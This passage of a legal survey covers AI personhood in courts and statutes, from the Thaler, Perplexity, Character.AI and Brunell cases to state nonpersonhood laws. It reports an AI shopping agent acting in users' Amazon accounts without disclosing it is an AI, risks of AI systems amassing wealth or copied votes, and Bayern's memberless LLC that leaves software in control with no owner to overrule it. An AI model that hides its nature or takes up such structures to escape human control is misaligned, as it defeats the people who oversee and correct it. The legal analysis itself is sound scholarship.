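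The South African grant didn't help Thaler abroad either. Under the Paris Convention, the main treaty on industrial property, each country's patents are independent, so one country's grant doesn't oblige another to follow. In Switzerland, Thaler argued that the Patent Cooperation Treaty limits the evidence a national office may demand, so the Swiss office had to accept the inventor named in his international application. The court disagreed because the treaty lets an office ask questions when it has reasonable doubts, and naming DABUS as the inventor was enough to raise them.

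If Thaler receives a Swiss patent, it will name him as the inventor, and more than seven years of its 20-year term have already passed.

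## United States courts: AI systems as authors, speakers and would-be persons

Thaler lost his American patent case because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". Most federal statutes use the broader word "person", which often covers companies. To decide whether "person" in one of these statutes covers an AI system, a court first looks for a definition in the statute itself. If there is none, it turns to the Dictionary Act, a federal law that gives default meanings for common words "unless the context indicates otherwise". Under that Act, "person" and "whoever" include corporations, partnerships, societies and similar bodies "as well as individuals". A lawyer could argue from the word "include" that the list is open, but everything on it is either a human being or an organisation of human beings.

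In 2014 the US Supreme Court used this default to decide that Hobby Lobby, a family-owned chain of craft shops, was a "person" under a statute that protects religious exercise. In 1993 the Court had found that context overrode the default when an association of prisoners wanted to sue without paying court fees. The statute required a "person" to swear to being too poor to pay, and the Court thought only a human being could be poor in that sense.

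New York's habeas corpus statute lets a "person" challenge an unlawful detention but doesn't define the word, so judges there reason from earlier cases and the purpose of the remedy. This kind of common-law reasoning gives courts the most freedom to treat an AI system as a person, unless the legislature has settled the question by statute, as Idaho's and Utah's have.

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can enter a user's Amazon account and buy things. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and won a preliminary injunction in March. The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from the western states, overturned the injunction in August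 2026. The court had to interpret the word "whoever" in the act, and the law firm ZwillGen quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

Ballard Spahr (2026) explains that the court treated the user, rather than Perplexity's assistant, as the one who accessed Amazon's computers, partly because the software sent what was on the screen through the user's own device. Perplexity therefore benefited from the ruling that its agent was not a person. In the Canadian case about Air Canada's chatbot, by contrast, the company that ran the software had to pay. Calling an AI system a tool implies that a human or a company is responsible, but a court still has to decide which one. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, warns against reading too much into the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which depended on how this assistant worked and doesn't rule out claims in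 contract or tort.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Thaler also tested whether a machine can be an author. In May 2019 he applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture, and it refused twice more when he asked it to reconsider. In 2023 a federal district court upheld the refusal and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright".

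The D.C. Circuit agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Copyright Act of 1976 doesn't define "author", so Judge Millett looked at what the rest of the Act assumes about authors. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and a machine can't own anything. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some of an author's rights pass to a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren. The owner has to sign any transfer, and under the Dictionary Act a mark counts as a signature only if the person making it intended it as one. Joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. The Copyright Act also refers to authors' nationality and domicile, while it treats machines as things that their owners maintain and repair.

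Most of these points are weak on their own. Many authors have no children, and Millett acknowledged that married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though the law barred them from owning their copyrights. She relied on the provisions taken together and on history. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, and a commission that Congress set up the following year later called the computer "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. That description is reasonable evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, though it fits current AI systems poorly.

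Thaler's better argument was that companies can already be authors. When an employee writes a manual at work, the employer is "considered the author" under the Act, and Thaler claimed to be in the same position as his machine's employer. Millett replied that Congress had chosen the word "considered" carefully. The employer receives the rights in a work that a human created, so if no human created it, there are no rights to receive.

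This reply separates authorship from legal personhood. A company is a legal person, yet on Millett's reading it can't be an author in its own right. If a state made the Creativity Machine a legal person, the machine might be able to buy copyrights, but it still wouldn't be the author of its own pictures. By contrast, the married women she mentioned were authors who could not own what they wrote.

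Millett did not decide whether the Constitution, which lets Congress protect the writings of "Authors", would allow Congress to count machines as authors. She also did not decide whether Thaler was himself the author because he had built and used the Creativity Machine. He had repeatedly told the Copyright Office that the picture lacked traditional human authorship, and he raised that argument too late. The case therefore largely leaves open how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI to count as its author. In 2023 the Copyright Office refused to register the AI-generated images in a comic book even though the application named a human author.

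Thaler argued that the rule would discourage creativity. Millett answered that machines don't respond to economic incentives, though she acknowledged that future ones might and left that problem to Congress. Kurki's imagined trading system would respond to them, since fines could deter it.

The full D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2025, and none of its judges asked for a vote. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear it, as the government's lawyers had urged, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). The refusal ended Thaler's case but doesn't mean the Supreme Court agreed with Millett's reasoning.

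### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of such conversations. She argued that the app was a defective product and that the company had been negligent.

The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on the basis of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. It argued mainly that users have a right to receive speech whatever its source. Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, reports that the company also quoted Justice Scalia's remark that the amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers".

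Garcia's lawyers responded by citing the case of Blackie the Talking Cat. Blackie's owners had trained him to make sounds resembling human speech and asked the public for contributions. When the city of Augusta, Georgia, made them buy a business licence, they sued. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to hear a claim that the city had violated Blackie's freedom of speech, because a cat is not a person.

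Judge Anne Conway's order of 21 May 2025, which Garcia (2025) attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* for a Senate hearing, accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller rely on the rights of young men whom a state had barred from buying beer. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

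Conway took her test from a 2024 opinion by Justice Barrett. Barrett had asked whether a social media company makes an expressive choice if it lets a language model decide which posts are "hateful" and remove them. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like that situation than one in which people choose the message and software carries it out. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In a footnote she cited Blackie's case and added that a chatbot is not a person either, so the Bill of Rights doesn't protect it.

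Conway didn't hold that the output was unprotected, and the company could have tried again with more evidence. The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called the protection of AI output "an issue with profound implications for free speech". In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeal court settled the point, so other judges are free to disagree with Conway.

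Courts will probably have to consider the question soon. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) reports that OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in another suit over a teenager's suicide. Elon Musk's company xAI told a Colorado court that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is an expressive act.

### From protected speech to personhood

Even a complete victory for Character Technologies would not have made its chatbot a person, because the right to free speech could belong to the company that publishes the chatbot's words or to the people who receive them. A novel, for example, is protected speech but has no rights itself. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail from abroad without deciding whether the foreign senders had First Amendment rights. A court would have to treat the chatbot as a person only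 if it held that the chatbot itself had a right to speak.

Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks a ruling on speech could still lead to "de facto AI personhood". The cleanest path, in Ehrett's view, is for a court to treat a chatbot's words as its developer's own speech. The developer could then use the First Amendment against product liability claims and regulation, and the AI system would share in the company's protection. The concern about liability is reasonable, but personhood is a misleading name for the result, because the company would hold all the rights and could still sell or delete the system.

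Barrett's question suggests a more direct path. A court might find that no human made the expressive choice behind a chatbot's words but still want to protect the words. It could do so by relying on listeners' rights. If it said that the words expressed the system's own view, it would be recognising the system as a speaker, and lawyers would soon ask what other rights the system had. Because listeners' rights offer a much easier solution, a court is unlikely to go that far by accident.

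### The corporation as a precedent

Advocates of constitutional rights for AI systems will point out that corporations already have some. Ehrett writes that early American corporations had only the powers in their charters and that the courts gave them more over time. The best-known step was *Citizens United* (2010), in which the Supreme Court protected corporate spending on political speech. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge whom Ehrett quotes, has suggested that the rights of a sentient AI might mirror those of humans or corporations, perhaps including protection from unreasonable searches.

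How well the analogy between corporations and AI systems works depends on why corporations have these rights. In *Hobby Lobby*, the Supreme Court explained that protecting a company's religious exercise protects the people who own and control it. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI system, which has no members. In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) also bases corporate personhood on its benefits to people. Kalantry doesn't think AI personhood would bring comparable benefits, and notes that no court has yet granted it.

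Scalia's explanation, that the Constitution protects speech regardless of who is speaking, applies much more easily to an AI system. Ehrett, who opposes AI personhood, therefore wants legal scholars on the left and right to work on tying free speech more closely to human beings.

Even if courts accepted the comparison with corporations, AI systems would gain only some of the rights people have. Corporations can't vote, and unlike human defendants, they can't use the privilege against self-incrimination to withhold documents.

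### Elephants and chimpanzees

Animal rights lawyers have based their cases on the animals' own traits rather than on what would be useful to people. They use habeas corpus, a procedure that requires whoever is detaining a person to justify the detention to a court. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, brought such cases for two chimpanzees in New York, citing their self-awareness, planning and communication. It lost, in part because the judges thought chimpanzees couldn't bear legal duties. In 2022 it also lost a case for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, though two of the seven judges on New York's highest court dissented.

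The group then asked Colorado's courts to send five elderly elephants from a zoo to a sanctuary, and supplied statements from seven biologists about elephants' empathy and ability to learn. It lost again in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society and Bob Chastain* (2025), by a vote of 6 to 0 according to ABA Journal's *Elephants don't have standing to sue to leave the zoo*. Justice Berkenkotter wrote that the elephants could not use habeas corpus "because an elephant is not a person", and that the outcome did not depend on the court's regard for "these majestic animals".

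Ehrett expects lawyers to make similar arguments for AI systems, with far more money behind them. Language models appear to have many of the abilities that lawyers attributed to the chimpanzees. But the Colorado court did not reject the elephants' case because they lacked intelligence, so proving that an AI system is more intelligent than an elephant would not be enough to win.

The argument about duties might apply differently to AI systems than to animals. Ehrett thinks it excludes AI systems too, because it is unclear how one could face legal consequences. But a system that could keep contracts and pay fines from its own assets would be less open to that objection than a chimpanzee is. Its case would be weaker on the capacity to suffer, which hardly anyone doubts that elephants have.

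Habeas corpus would also be an awkward remedy because a large model can run only on suitable hardware, whereas an elephant can be moved to a sanctuary. Ehrett compares the model to a fish in an aquarium. The company that owns the hardware could become the one speaking for the system's interests, and might invoke them to resist regulation.

### AI systems in court in 2026

OpenAI has used ChatGPT's lack of personhood as a defence. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois over a woman who had settled a disability benefits claim and wanted to reopen it. Her lawyer had told her she couldn't, according to Kalish (2026) in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Nippon says she then used ChatGPT to flood the court with documents, and accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. OpenAI answered that "ChatGPT is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according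 to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

OpenAI is right about ChatGPT's legal status, but that doesn't settle the claim, because Nippon sued the company, not the chatbot. The court still has to decide whether a company practises law when its software drafts a brief. Illinois has had a law against corporations practising law since 1917, but Nippon relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending in October 2026.

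In March 2026, Seth Brunell, a Vermont man, asked the Vermont Superior Court for an emergency order to stop planned changes to OpenAI's software. He said the changes would destroy four entities he had found in it, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and he claimed to act as their guardian. Judge Daniel Richardson refused the same day (*Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC*, 2026).

Richardson wrote that the motion "skips several ontological and legal steps". Brunell had assumed that his chat logs revealed autonomous beings with free will, that their rights outweighed OpenAI's right to control its own software, and that they could choose him as their representative. Even someone who takes AI minds seriously would find the first assumption hard to prove. Ehrett points out that a chatbot is an interface to a model that runs across many data centres, so it is unclear whether the person would be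 the model, the chatbot or a character that appears in one user's conversations.

Judge Richardson didn't need to settle any of this, because people generally can't go to court to enforce someone else's rights, and Brunell was neither a lawyer nor in any legal relationship with the four entities. The Whanganui River doesn't have this problem, because a statute appoints an office to act for it. Brunell's own losses seemed to be contractual and financial, which did not justify an emergency order. Richardson said he would hold a hearing once Brunell had formally notified OpenAI of the case.

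## United States state laws that deny AI legal personhood

Vermont has no statute on whether an AI system can be a person, so Judge Richardson had to use ordinary rules about who may sue on someone else's behalf. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have nonpersonhood statutes, which say that AI is not or may not become a legal person. Legislators in eight more states have considered similar bills, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola's summary of their survey of the movement.

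| State | Law | What it does | What it covers besides AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720 (2022) | Bans the granting of personhood | Environmental elements, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | House Bill 1361 (2023) | Defines "person" | Environmental elements, animals, inanimate objects |
| Utah | House Bill 249 (2024) | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood | Ten more categories, from land and plants to weather |
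| Tennessee | Senate Bill 837 (2026) | Defines "person" | Algorithms, software, hardware, machines |

### Bans and definitions

Sources give two numbers for the Idaho law because there were two bills. In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican state representative, introduced House Bill 647, which denied personhood to AI, "animals" and "inanimate objects", among other things. Read literally, it also denied personhood to human beings, who are animals, and arguably to companies. On 1 March she introduced House Bill 720, which added the word "nonhuman" and a sentence protecting companies, cities and other entities that Idaho already recognised. Liebman traces the change in detail. The governor signed House Bill 720 on 31 March.

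Idaho's statute says AI "shall not be granted personhood" but doesn't define personhood or specify who is barred from granting it. The statute is in the state code's chapter on parties to civil lawsuits, which suggests that its main use would be to keep an AI system, a river or an animal from being a party to a lawsuit.

As introduced, North Dakota's bill was the broadest of the four. It would have denied personhood, and "any right personhood entails", to corporations and government bodies as well as to AI and animals, so companies could not have owned property. Lawmakers replaced the ban with a definition of "person" that includes individuals, organisations and governments but not AI. Liebman therefore leaves North Dakota out of his list of nonpersonhood statutes, while Alexander and Caviola include it. Judges use such a definition to interpret the word "person" in other statutes, but it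 doesn't stop the legislature from giving an AI system rights under some other name.

The Utah Code bars government bodies from "granting" or "recognizing" legal personhood for eleven categories, including AI. Government bodies include the courts, the Legislature, city councils, and agencies that make rules or decide cases. The ban on recognition could matter if another state or country had already granted an AI system personhood. Companies are not among the eleven categories, so they are still legal persons.

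Utah also defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual", such as a company. Because the definition covers persons other than individuals, the ban rules out anything like the European Parliament's electronic person. The ban also applies to the Legislature itself, but because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can repeal or override it by passing another one.

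Tennessee's law is the only one of the four that deals with machines alone. State Representative Michele Reneau and State Senator Mark Pody filed it as matching bills in February 2025. Pody had earlier sponsored the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2535*, which would have excluded AI from the legal definition of "life". The new bill, *House Bill 849* (2025), excluded AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" but continued to include companies.

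The original bill also defined "human being" as starting at fertilisation, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. This would have put a position on abortion into a bill about software. In April 2026 the Senate removed the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" and passed the rest. FastDemocracy records votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, and the bill became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April. Some summaries, including the law firm Orrick's, still describe the longer version.

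Kalantry's *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states that deny AI personhood have also passed laws declaring embryos to be people, and asks how legislators justify treating the two differently. If embryos are persons because of what they could become, the same argument might one day apply to AI. The two positions are consistent, however, if personhood depends on being human rather than on potential, as most of the sponsors seem to believe.

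### From rivers to software

These laws began as a reaction to campaigns for legal rights for nature and animals. In 2020 Florida barred its local governments from giving legal rights to plants, animals or bodies of water, after residents of Orange County tried to secure rights for two rivers. Nichols told Idaho's Senate committee that the farm industry had brought the subject to her because it feared that farm animals would be given rights. She conceded that nobody was pursuing nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive".

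Nichols's evidence came from elsewhere, and Liebman shows that all of it was wrong. She cited an oak in Athens, Georgia, that supposedly owns itself and a house, but no court has ever ruled on the tree's status, and according to local legend, it was given only the land within eight feet. She also cited an orangutan named Sandra, whose personhood had supposedly followed her from Argentina to Florida, but an Argentine appeals court had already cancelled the ruling that made Sandra a person. Her only example about machines was a planned brothel with robot workers in Houston. She said the robots were about to get workers' rights, but Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this, and the city had banned the business.

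One Idaho senator did address machines on the floor, saying "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count."

AI came first on the Utah bill's list of things denied personhood, but the debate was mostly about water. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that campaigners hoped legal personhood could help get more water to the shrinking Great Salt Lake. In a Utah State University poll, 60% of respondents supported protecting the lake through rights of nature. Walt Brooks, the bill's sponsor, complained that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon, citing a Brazilian river, dairy cows and Happy the elephant.

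Other states then copied Utah's text. In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights, and three months later a state representative introduced a bill against what he called a "radical, anti-development agenda". The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, by Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, finds the same eleven categories and definitions in bills from Washington, South Carolina and Missouri. The categories include AI, weather and atmospheric gases.

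Since 2025 most new bills have dealt only with AI, and they have attracted broader support. Democrats can vote for such a bill without also denying personhood to animals or lakes. On the earlier bills in Idaho and Utah, Republicans voted 162 to 5 in favor and Democrats 34 to 3 against, by Liebman's count. In 2026 Oklahoma's House passed a bill against AI personhood by 94 votes to 2. That margin, like the one in Tennessee's House, required many Democratic votes, although Tennessee's Senate may have split along party lines.

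### The bills on sentience and marriage

None of the four enacted laws mentions consciousness or sentience, but some of the newer bills do. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar the law from regarding any AI system as conscious, self-aware or having similar "traits of living beings", according to The Regulatory Review. A Missouri bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, would have declared AI systems "non-sentient entities" throughout state law. Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959 contained a similar declaration.

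*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) reports that these bills also list things an AI system may not do, such as marry, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm. Such a list is easier to apply than Idaho's one-line ban, because a judge can more easily tell whether someone has transferred a house to an AI system than whether someone has "granted personhood" to it.

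By December 2026, none of these bills had become law. Wisconsin's and Missouri's failed when the 2026 legislative sessions ended. Oklahoma's passed the House, but the Senate did not approve it before the session ended. Bills in Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Washington have also lapsed. Ohio's is still pending, but it will expire with the legislature's term at the end of December unless both chambers pass it first.

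Kentucky may also pass a law denying that AI is a person. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, announced the bill in September. It would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. The legislature can't take it up before January 2027.

Declaring that AI is not sentient differs from banning AI personhood. Ownership exists only through law, so a legislature can decide who may own property, but it can't decide whether a machine feels anything. Alexander and Caviola think it shouldn't try. Rost notes that legislatures often turn scientific findings into legal definitions, such as those of death and intoxication, but those definitions rest on broad scientific agreement. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any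 leading theory. He also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance of AI with some form of "inner experience" within a decade.

Courts would need an instruction to treat AI as non-sentient mainly if another law protected sentient machines, and a legislature that passed such a law would presumably have changed its mind about them. This weakens a possible defense of these bills, that "non-sentient" is only an instruction to courts.

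### The sponsors' reasons

Reneau's main argument, made in *Machines Are Tools. People Are Persons*, is that elected representatives should define "person" in the code, because otherwise courts will decide whether advanced AI qualifies. She added that a machine cannot be jailed or stand trial. This is less persuasive than it sounds, because a company cannot be jailed either, and her bill kept companies among the persons. However, a company can pay a fine, while AI systems own nothing to pay one with.

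Religion is the second reason. Pody, who sponsored the bill in Tennessee's Senate, wanted a line between AI and "God-created life", according to Tennessee House Republicans. Thaddeus Claggett, Ohio's sponsor, relies on *imago Dei*, the doctrine that God made only human beings in his image. He told reporters that a donkey would not become human by learning to speak. Ehrett argues that the American tradition of natural rights was built on beliefs about the created nature of human beings.

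The belief that God made humans in his image gives those who hold it a coherent reason to deny AI systems the rights people have simply as human beings. It is a weaker reason to deny them the kind of status a company has, because Tennessee's law calls corporations persons even though no sponsor thinks God made corporations in his image.

Tennessee's sponsors also mentioned teenagers who died by suicide after forming attachments to chatbots. Alexander and Caviola find the connection to personhood tenuous, and they seem right, because a child can become attached to a chatbot whatever its legal status. Megan Garcia sued the companies over her son's death, and they were already legal persons. China's rules on AI companions address this danger much more directly by forbidding virtual partners for minors.

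Some academics also defend the laws. Terjesen and Ryall (2026), in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, say the legislatures are drawing a line that "philosophy, law, and common sense all demand". Critics on the left have reached a similar view of robot rights for a different reason. Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale, whom Liebman quotes, call the idea "a smoke screen" for the harm that AI companies do to people now. Chesterman also opposes AI personhood today, but he argues that states should refrain from granting it for now, which doesn't require a law against it.

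### Who takes the blame

Legislators worry most that companies will blame their software. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said he wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". A ban on AI personhood prevents the tactic Chesterman described, in which a manufacturer tells the victim to sue a machine that owns nothing.

Tennessee's Public Chapter 781 does nothing else for the victim, however. Someone injured by an AI system there still has to show that a human or a company is liable under the state's ordinary rules, and the statute doesn't say which one. Air Canada lost its case without any such statute. California's AB 316 addresses the problem more directly, since it rules out the defence that the AI system acted autonomously. The criminal part of Camuel's proposal is similar. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026)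 describes the aim as ensuring that people can't avoid criminal responsibility just because they used AI to carry out the conduct.

Some legal scholars share this worry but reach the opposite conclusion. They think it may soon be necessary to pursue the AI itself as well as the company, according to *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026). Alexander and Caviola take this view because they expect advanced agents to widen the responsibility gap.

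The strict liability that the European Parliament proposed in 2020 is still the best way to fill that gap. Alexander and Caviola, whose case for personhood is about later systems, accept that strict liability may be enough for today's language models.

### Closing the question early

That case rests on incentives. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work Alexander and Caviola cite, argue that advanced AI systems should perhaps be able to own property and make contracts so that the law can influence their behavior. An agent with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them. If a court could take those away, the agent would have a reason to obey the law whether or not it was conscious. Kurki's imagined trading system works the same way.

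Alexander and Caviola don't claim to know that this would succeed, and they list serious risks. An AI system that can own companies could accumulate wealth and political power at everyone else's expense, and a developer could create thousands of voters by copying an agent. They also speculate that voting might teach AI systems civic norms, but that benefit is hard to take seriously next to the risk of copied voters. They conclude that legislatures should ban particular things they have good reason to fear, such as AI voting or marriage, and study the rest.

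This is a sensible objection to Utah's law, which covers every kind of legal status. It applies less to Tennessee's, because lawmakers there could already create a narrow liability status for AI without breaking any prohibition. But even in Utah, the ban is mostly a political obstacle. A legislator who wanted to try a small experiment would first have to persuade colleagues to repeal a law that recognises only humans and their organisations, and opponents would use the existing law as an argument.

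Rost objects that no state has planned for the possibility that it is wrong. None of the laws or bills he examined has a sunset clause, which would make the law expire unless the legislature renewed it, or any other procedure for reviewing it as the science changes. None distinguishes current AI systems from later ones. He suggests a ten-year sunset clause, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies reports that scientific understanding has materially changed. He models the review on Britain's standing committee on animal sentience.

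Rost also warns that such laws could discourage research. He compares them to a 1996 restriction in which Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but funding for it fell by 96%. Rost concedes that the AI laws work differently. The comparison is weak because the gun research depended on money from Congress, which had also passed the restriction, while Idaho and Utah don't finance most work on AI consciousness.

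His sunset proposal is stronger. Oklahoma's sponsor would still have got what he said he wanted, since companies would have been unable to blame their software for the next ten years. But a sunset doesn't solve the problem with declaring that AI has no inner life. A legislature that doesn't know whether this is true would do better to leave the statement out than to let it expire.

### The clash with legal theory

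Liebman objects that the statutes fit neither the Orthodox View of legal personhood nor the bundle theory. Cruelty laws in Utah and Idaho require owners to feed and shelter certain animals, and they punish torture. Liebman interprets these duties as owed to the animals, which makes the animals legal persons of a limited kind under the Orthodox View. The nonpersonhood statutes deny these animals personhood but leave the cruelty laws in force.

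Utah's pet trusts make the contradiction clearer. A Utah resident can leave money in a trust that names a dog as the beneficiary. Jake Davis of the Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the elephant cases, argues that this already treats pets as persons for one purpose (Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*).

Liebman thinks Kurki's bundle theory doesn't make the statutes workable, because it has no sharp border between persons and non-persons for a legislature to enforce. He considers three things a ban might mean. It might forbid an AI system or an animal to have any incident of personhood, but that would conflict with the cruelty laws and pet trusts. It might forbid only the complete set, but even young children lack the complete set, so the ban would leave open which incidents an AI system could hold. Or it might forbid enough incidents to make something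 a person, but no one knows how many that is. The statutes leave unclear whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but not to property, or whether a city could tax an AI system.

Legislatures don't have to follow a philosopher's theory, and Liebman's best examples are about animals. There are no cruelty laws or trusts for AI systems, so the bans don't conflict with anything the states have already granted them. Applied to AI, his argument is a prediction about future laws. If a state passes a modest law for the benefit of some future AI system, lawyers will be able to argue that the ban cancels it, and the text of the ban won't settle whether they are right.

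Linda Halsey, an Idaho scholar whom Liebman cites, thinks the conflict already exists in companies run by AI systems, because Idaho treats the company as a person but denies personhood to the AI. The two rules can be consistent, since the company can own the assets and owe the debts while the software that makes its decisions owns nothing, just as a director doesn't own the company's factory.

Liebman also thinks judges, who often tell animal rights lawyers to take their case to the legislature, should stop deferring on this question because the debates in Idaho and Utah were so badly informed. Reneau wants judges to defer. Poor legislative arguments are a good reason to criticise a law, but they don't by themselves justify moving the decision to the courts, and judges who know less about AI than they would like are not obviously a safer choice.

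### The suit against Utah

The Nonhuman Rights Project and the lawyer Joel Ban sued Utah on 29 January 2025, asking a court in Salt Lake City to strike down House Bill 249. Their main claim was that the statute violated the separation of powers. American judges develop the common law case by case, and the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) argued in its complaint that the statute was an "attempt to mandate legal conclusions" that prevented any court from considering whether a nonhuman being was a person. The plaintiffs also relied on the state constitution's guarantee of access to the courts, citing the pet trusts.

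The state argued in the Office of the Utah Attorney General's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025) that the law only wrote down a long-standing principle and took away no existing rights. Its first argument, however, was that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they were not the right people to sue. A plaintiff must ordinarily have been personally harmed, but the two plaintiffs didn't claim to have been and relied on an exception for matters of great public importance. The state replied that the Legislature had just abolished the exception, effective 7 May 2025. It added that other people, such as someone in a dispute over a pet trust, would be better placed to sue anyway.

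In its opposition to the motion, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) insisted that it was asking the court only to remove the barrier to a future case, not to make any animal a person.

The court dismissed the suit on 8 May 2025, one day after the exception ended. Liebman reports that it did so on justiciability grounds, meaning the court decided it could not hear the dispute, so it did not rule on whether the statute is constitutional. Rost described the case as pending a year later, but Liebman gives the date of the order and mentions no appeal.

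The separation-of-powers claim would have faced difficulties even with a better plaintiff. Legislatures routinely replace common-law rules with statutes, and the plaintiff accepted in the complaint that they may create and define the law. Utah would have more difficulty defending the statute if a judge thought the state constitution gave some nonhuman being a right, because a legislature can't override the constitution by ordinary law.

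Finding a plaintiff for AI would be harder than finding one for animals. The state suggested that a dispute over a pet or a zoo animal could produce someone with a real stake in the law, but an AI system can't sue in its own name, and a user who claims to speak for one would face the same obstacle Brunell did in Vermont. The most likely challenger is a company that loses business because Utah won't let its AI system hold property or sign contracts.

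### What changes today

These laws have little immediate effect, as Alexander and Caviola acknowledge, because no American court treats an AI system as a person. They don't ban any product or regulate how developers build one. Utah's lawyers told the court that House Bill 249 has no enforcement mechanism requiring the governor or the attorney general to act.

These laws mainly change what a state judge may do. New York's highest court had to write a long opinion about whether Happy the elephant could use habeas corpus. If someone in Utah filed the same petition for a chatbot, the judge could reject it in a paragraph by citing the statute, without asking how intelligent the chatbot is or whether it can suffer. A Tennessee judge would have a little more freedom, because that state's definition governs the word "person" in the state's code and, like the federal Dictionary Act, does not apply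 if the context requires another meaning.

State definitions also don't control federal law, so they don't determine whether an AI system is an "individual" under the Patent Act or a speaker under the First Amendment.

Alexander and Caviola point out that none of these laws addresses whether a corporation can operate through AI agents that are not legal persons. If such a business met the ordinary rules on who may form and manage a company, it could own a warehouse in Salt Lake City and sue its tenants, even though Utah would deny those rights to the software making every decision.

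## Companies run by AI: Argentina's bill, Delaware's sandbox and earlier workarounds

A company that works entirely through AI agents usually still has human owners. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a way for them to leave. His method relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form whose owners are called members. The members write an operating agreement, a contract that sets out who runs the company and how, and the law leaves most of its content to them. Bayern argued that the agreement could put software in charge:

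1. One person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement to govern what the company does.
3. The agreement commits the company to whatever an autonomous system decides.
4. The person withdraws, and the company has no members left.

If this works, the company is still a legal person and the agreement still binds it. The software owns nothing, but it controls a company that can hold a bank account, sign contracts and go to court, and no owner is left to overrule it.

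The fourth step is the doubtful one. Under the model LLC act that many states follow, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who reviewed the model act and New York's LLC law in 2018, concluded that a company without members was not viable. A further practical problem is that once the last member leaves, nobody inside the company can complain if the software violates the agreement.

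Bayern's second version never leaves a company without members. A person forms two LLCs with identical agreements that put software in charge, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member, so the 90-day period never starts. Corporate statutes often restrict this kind of circular ownership, but LLC statutes are less strict. No court seems to have ruled on either version.

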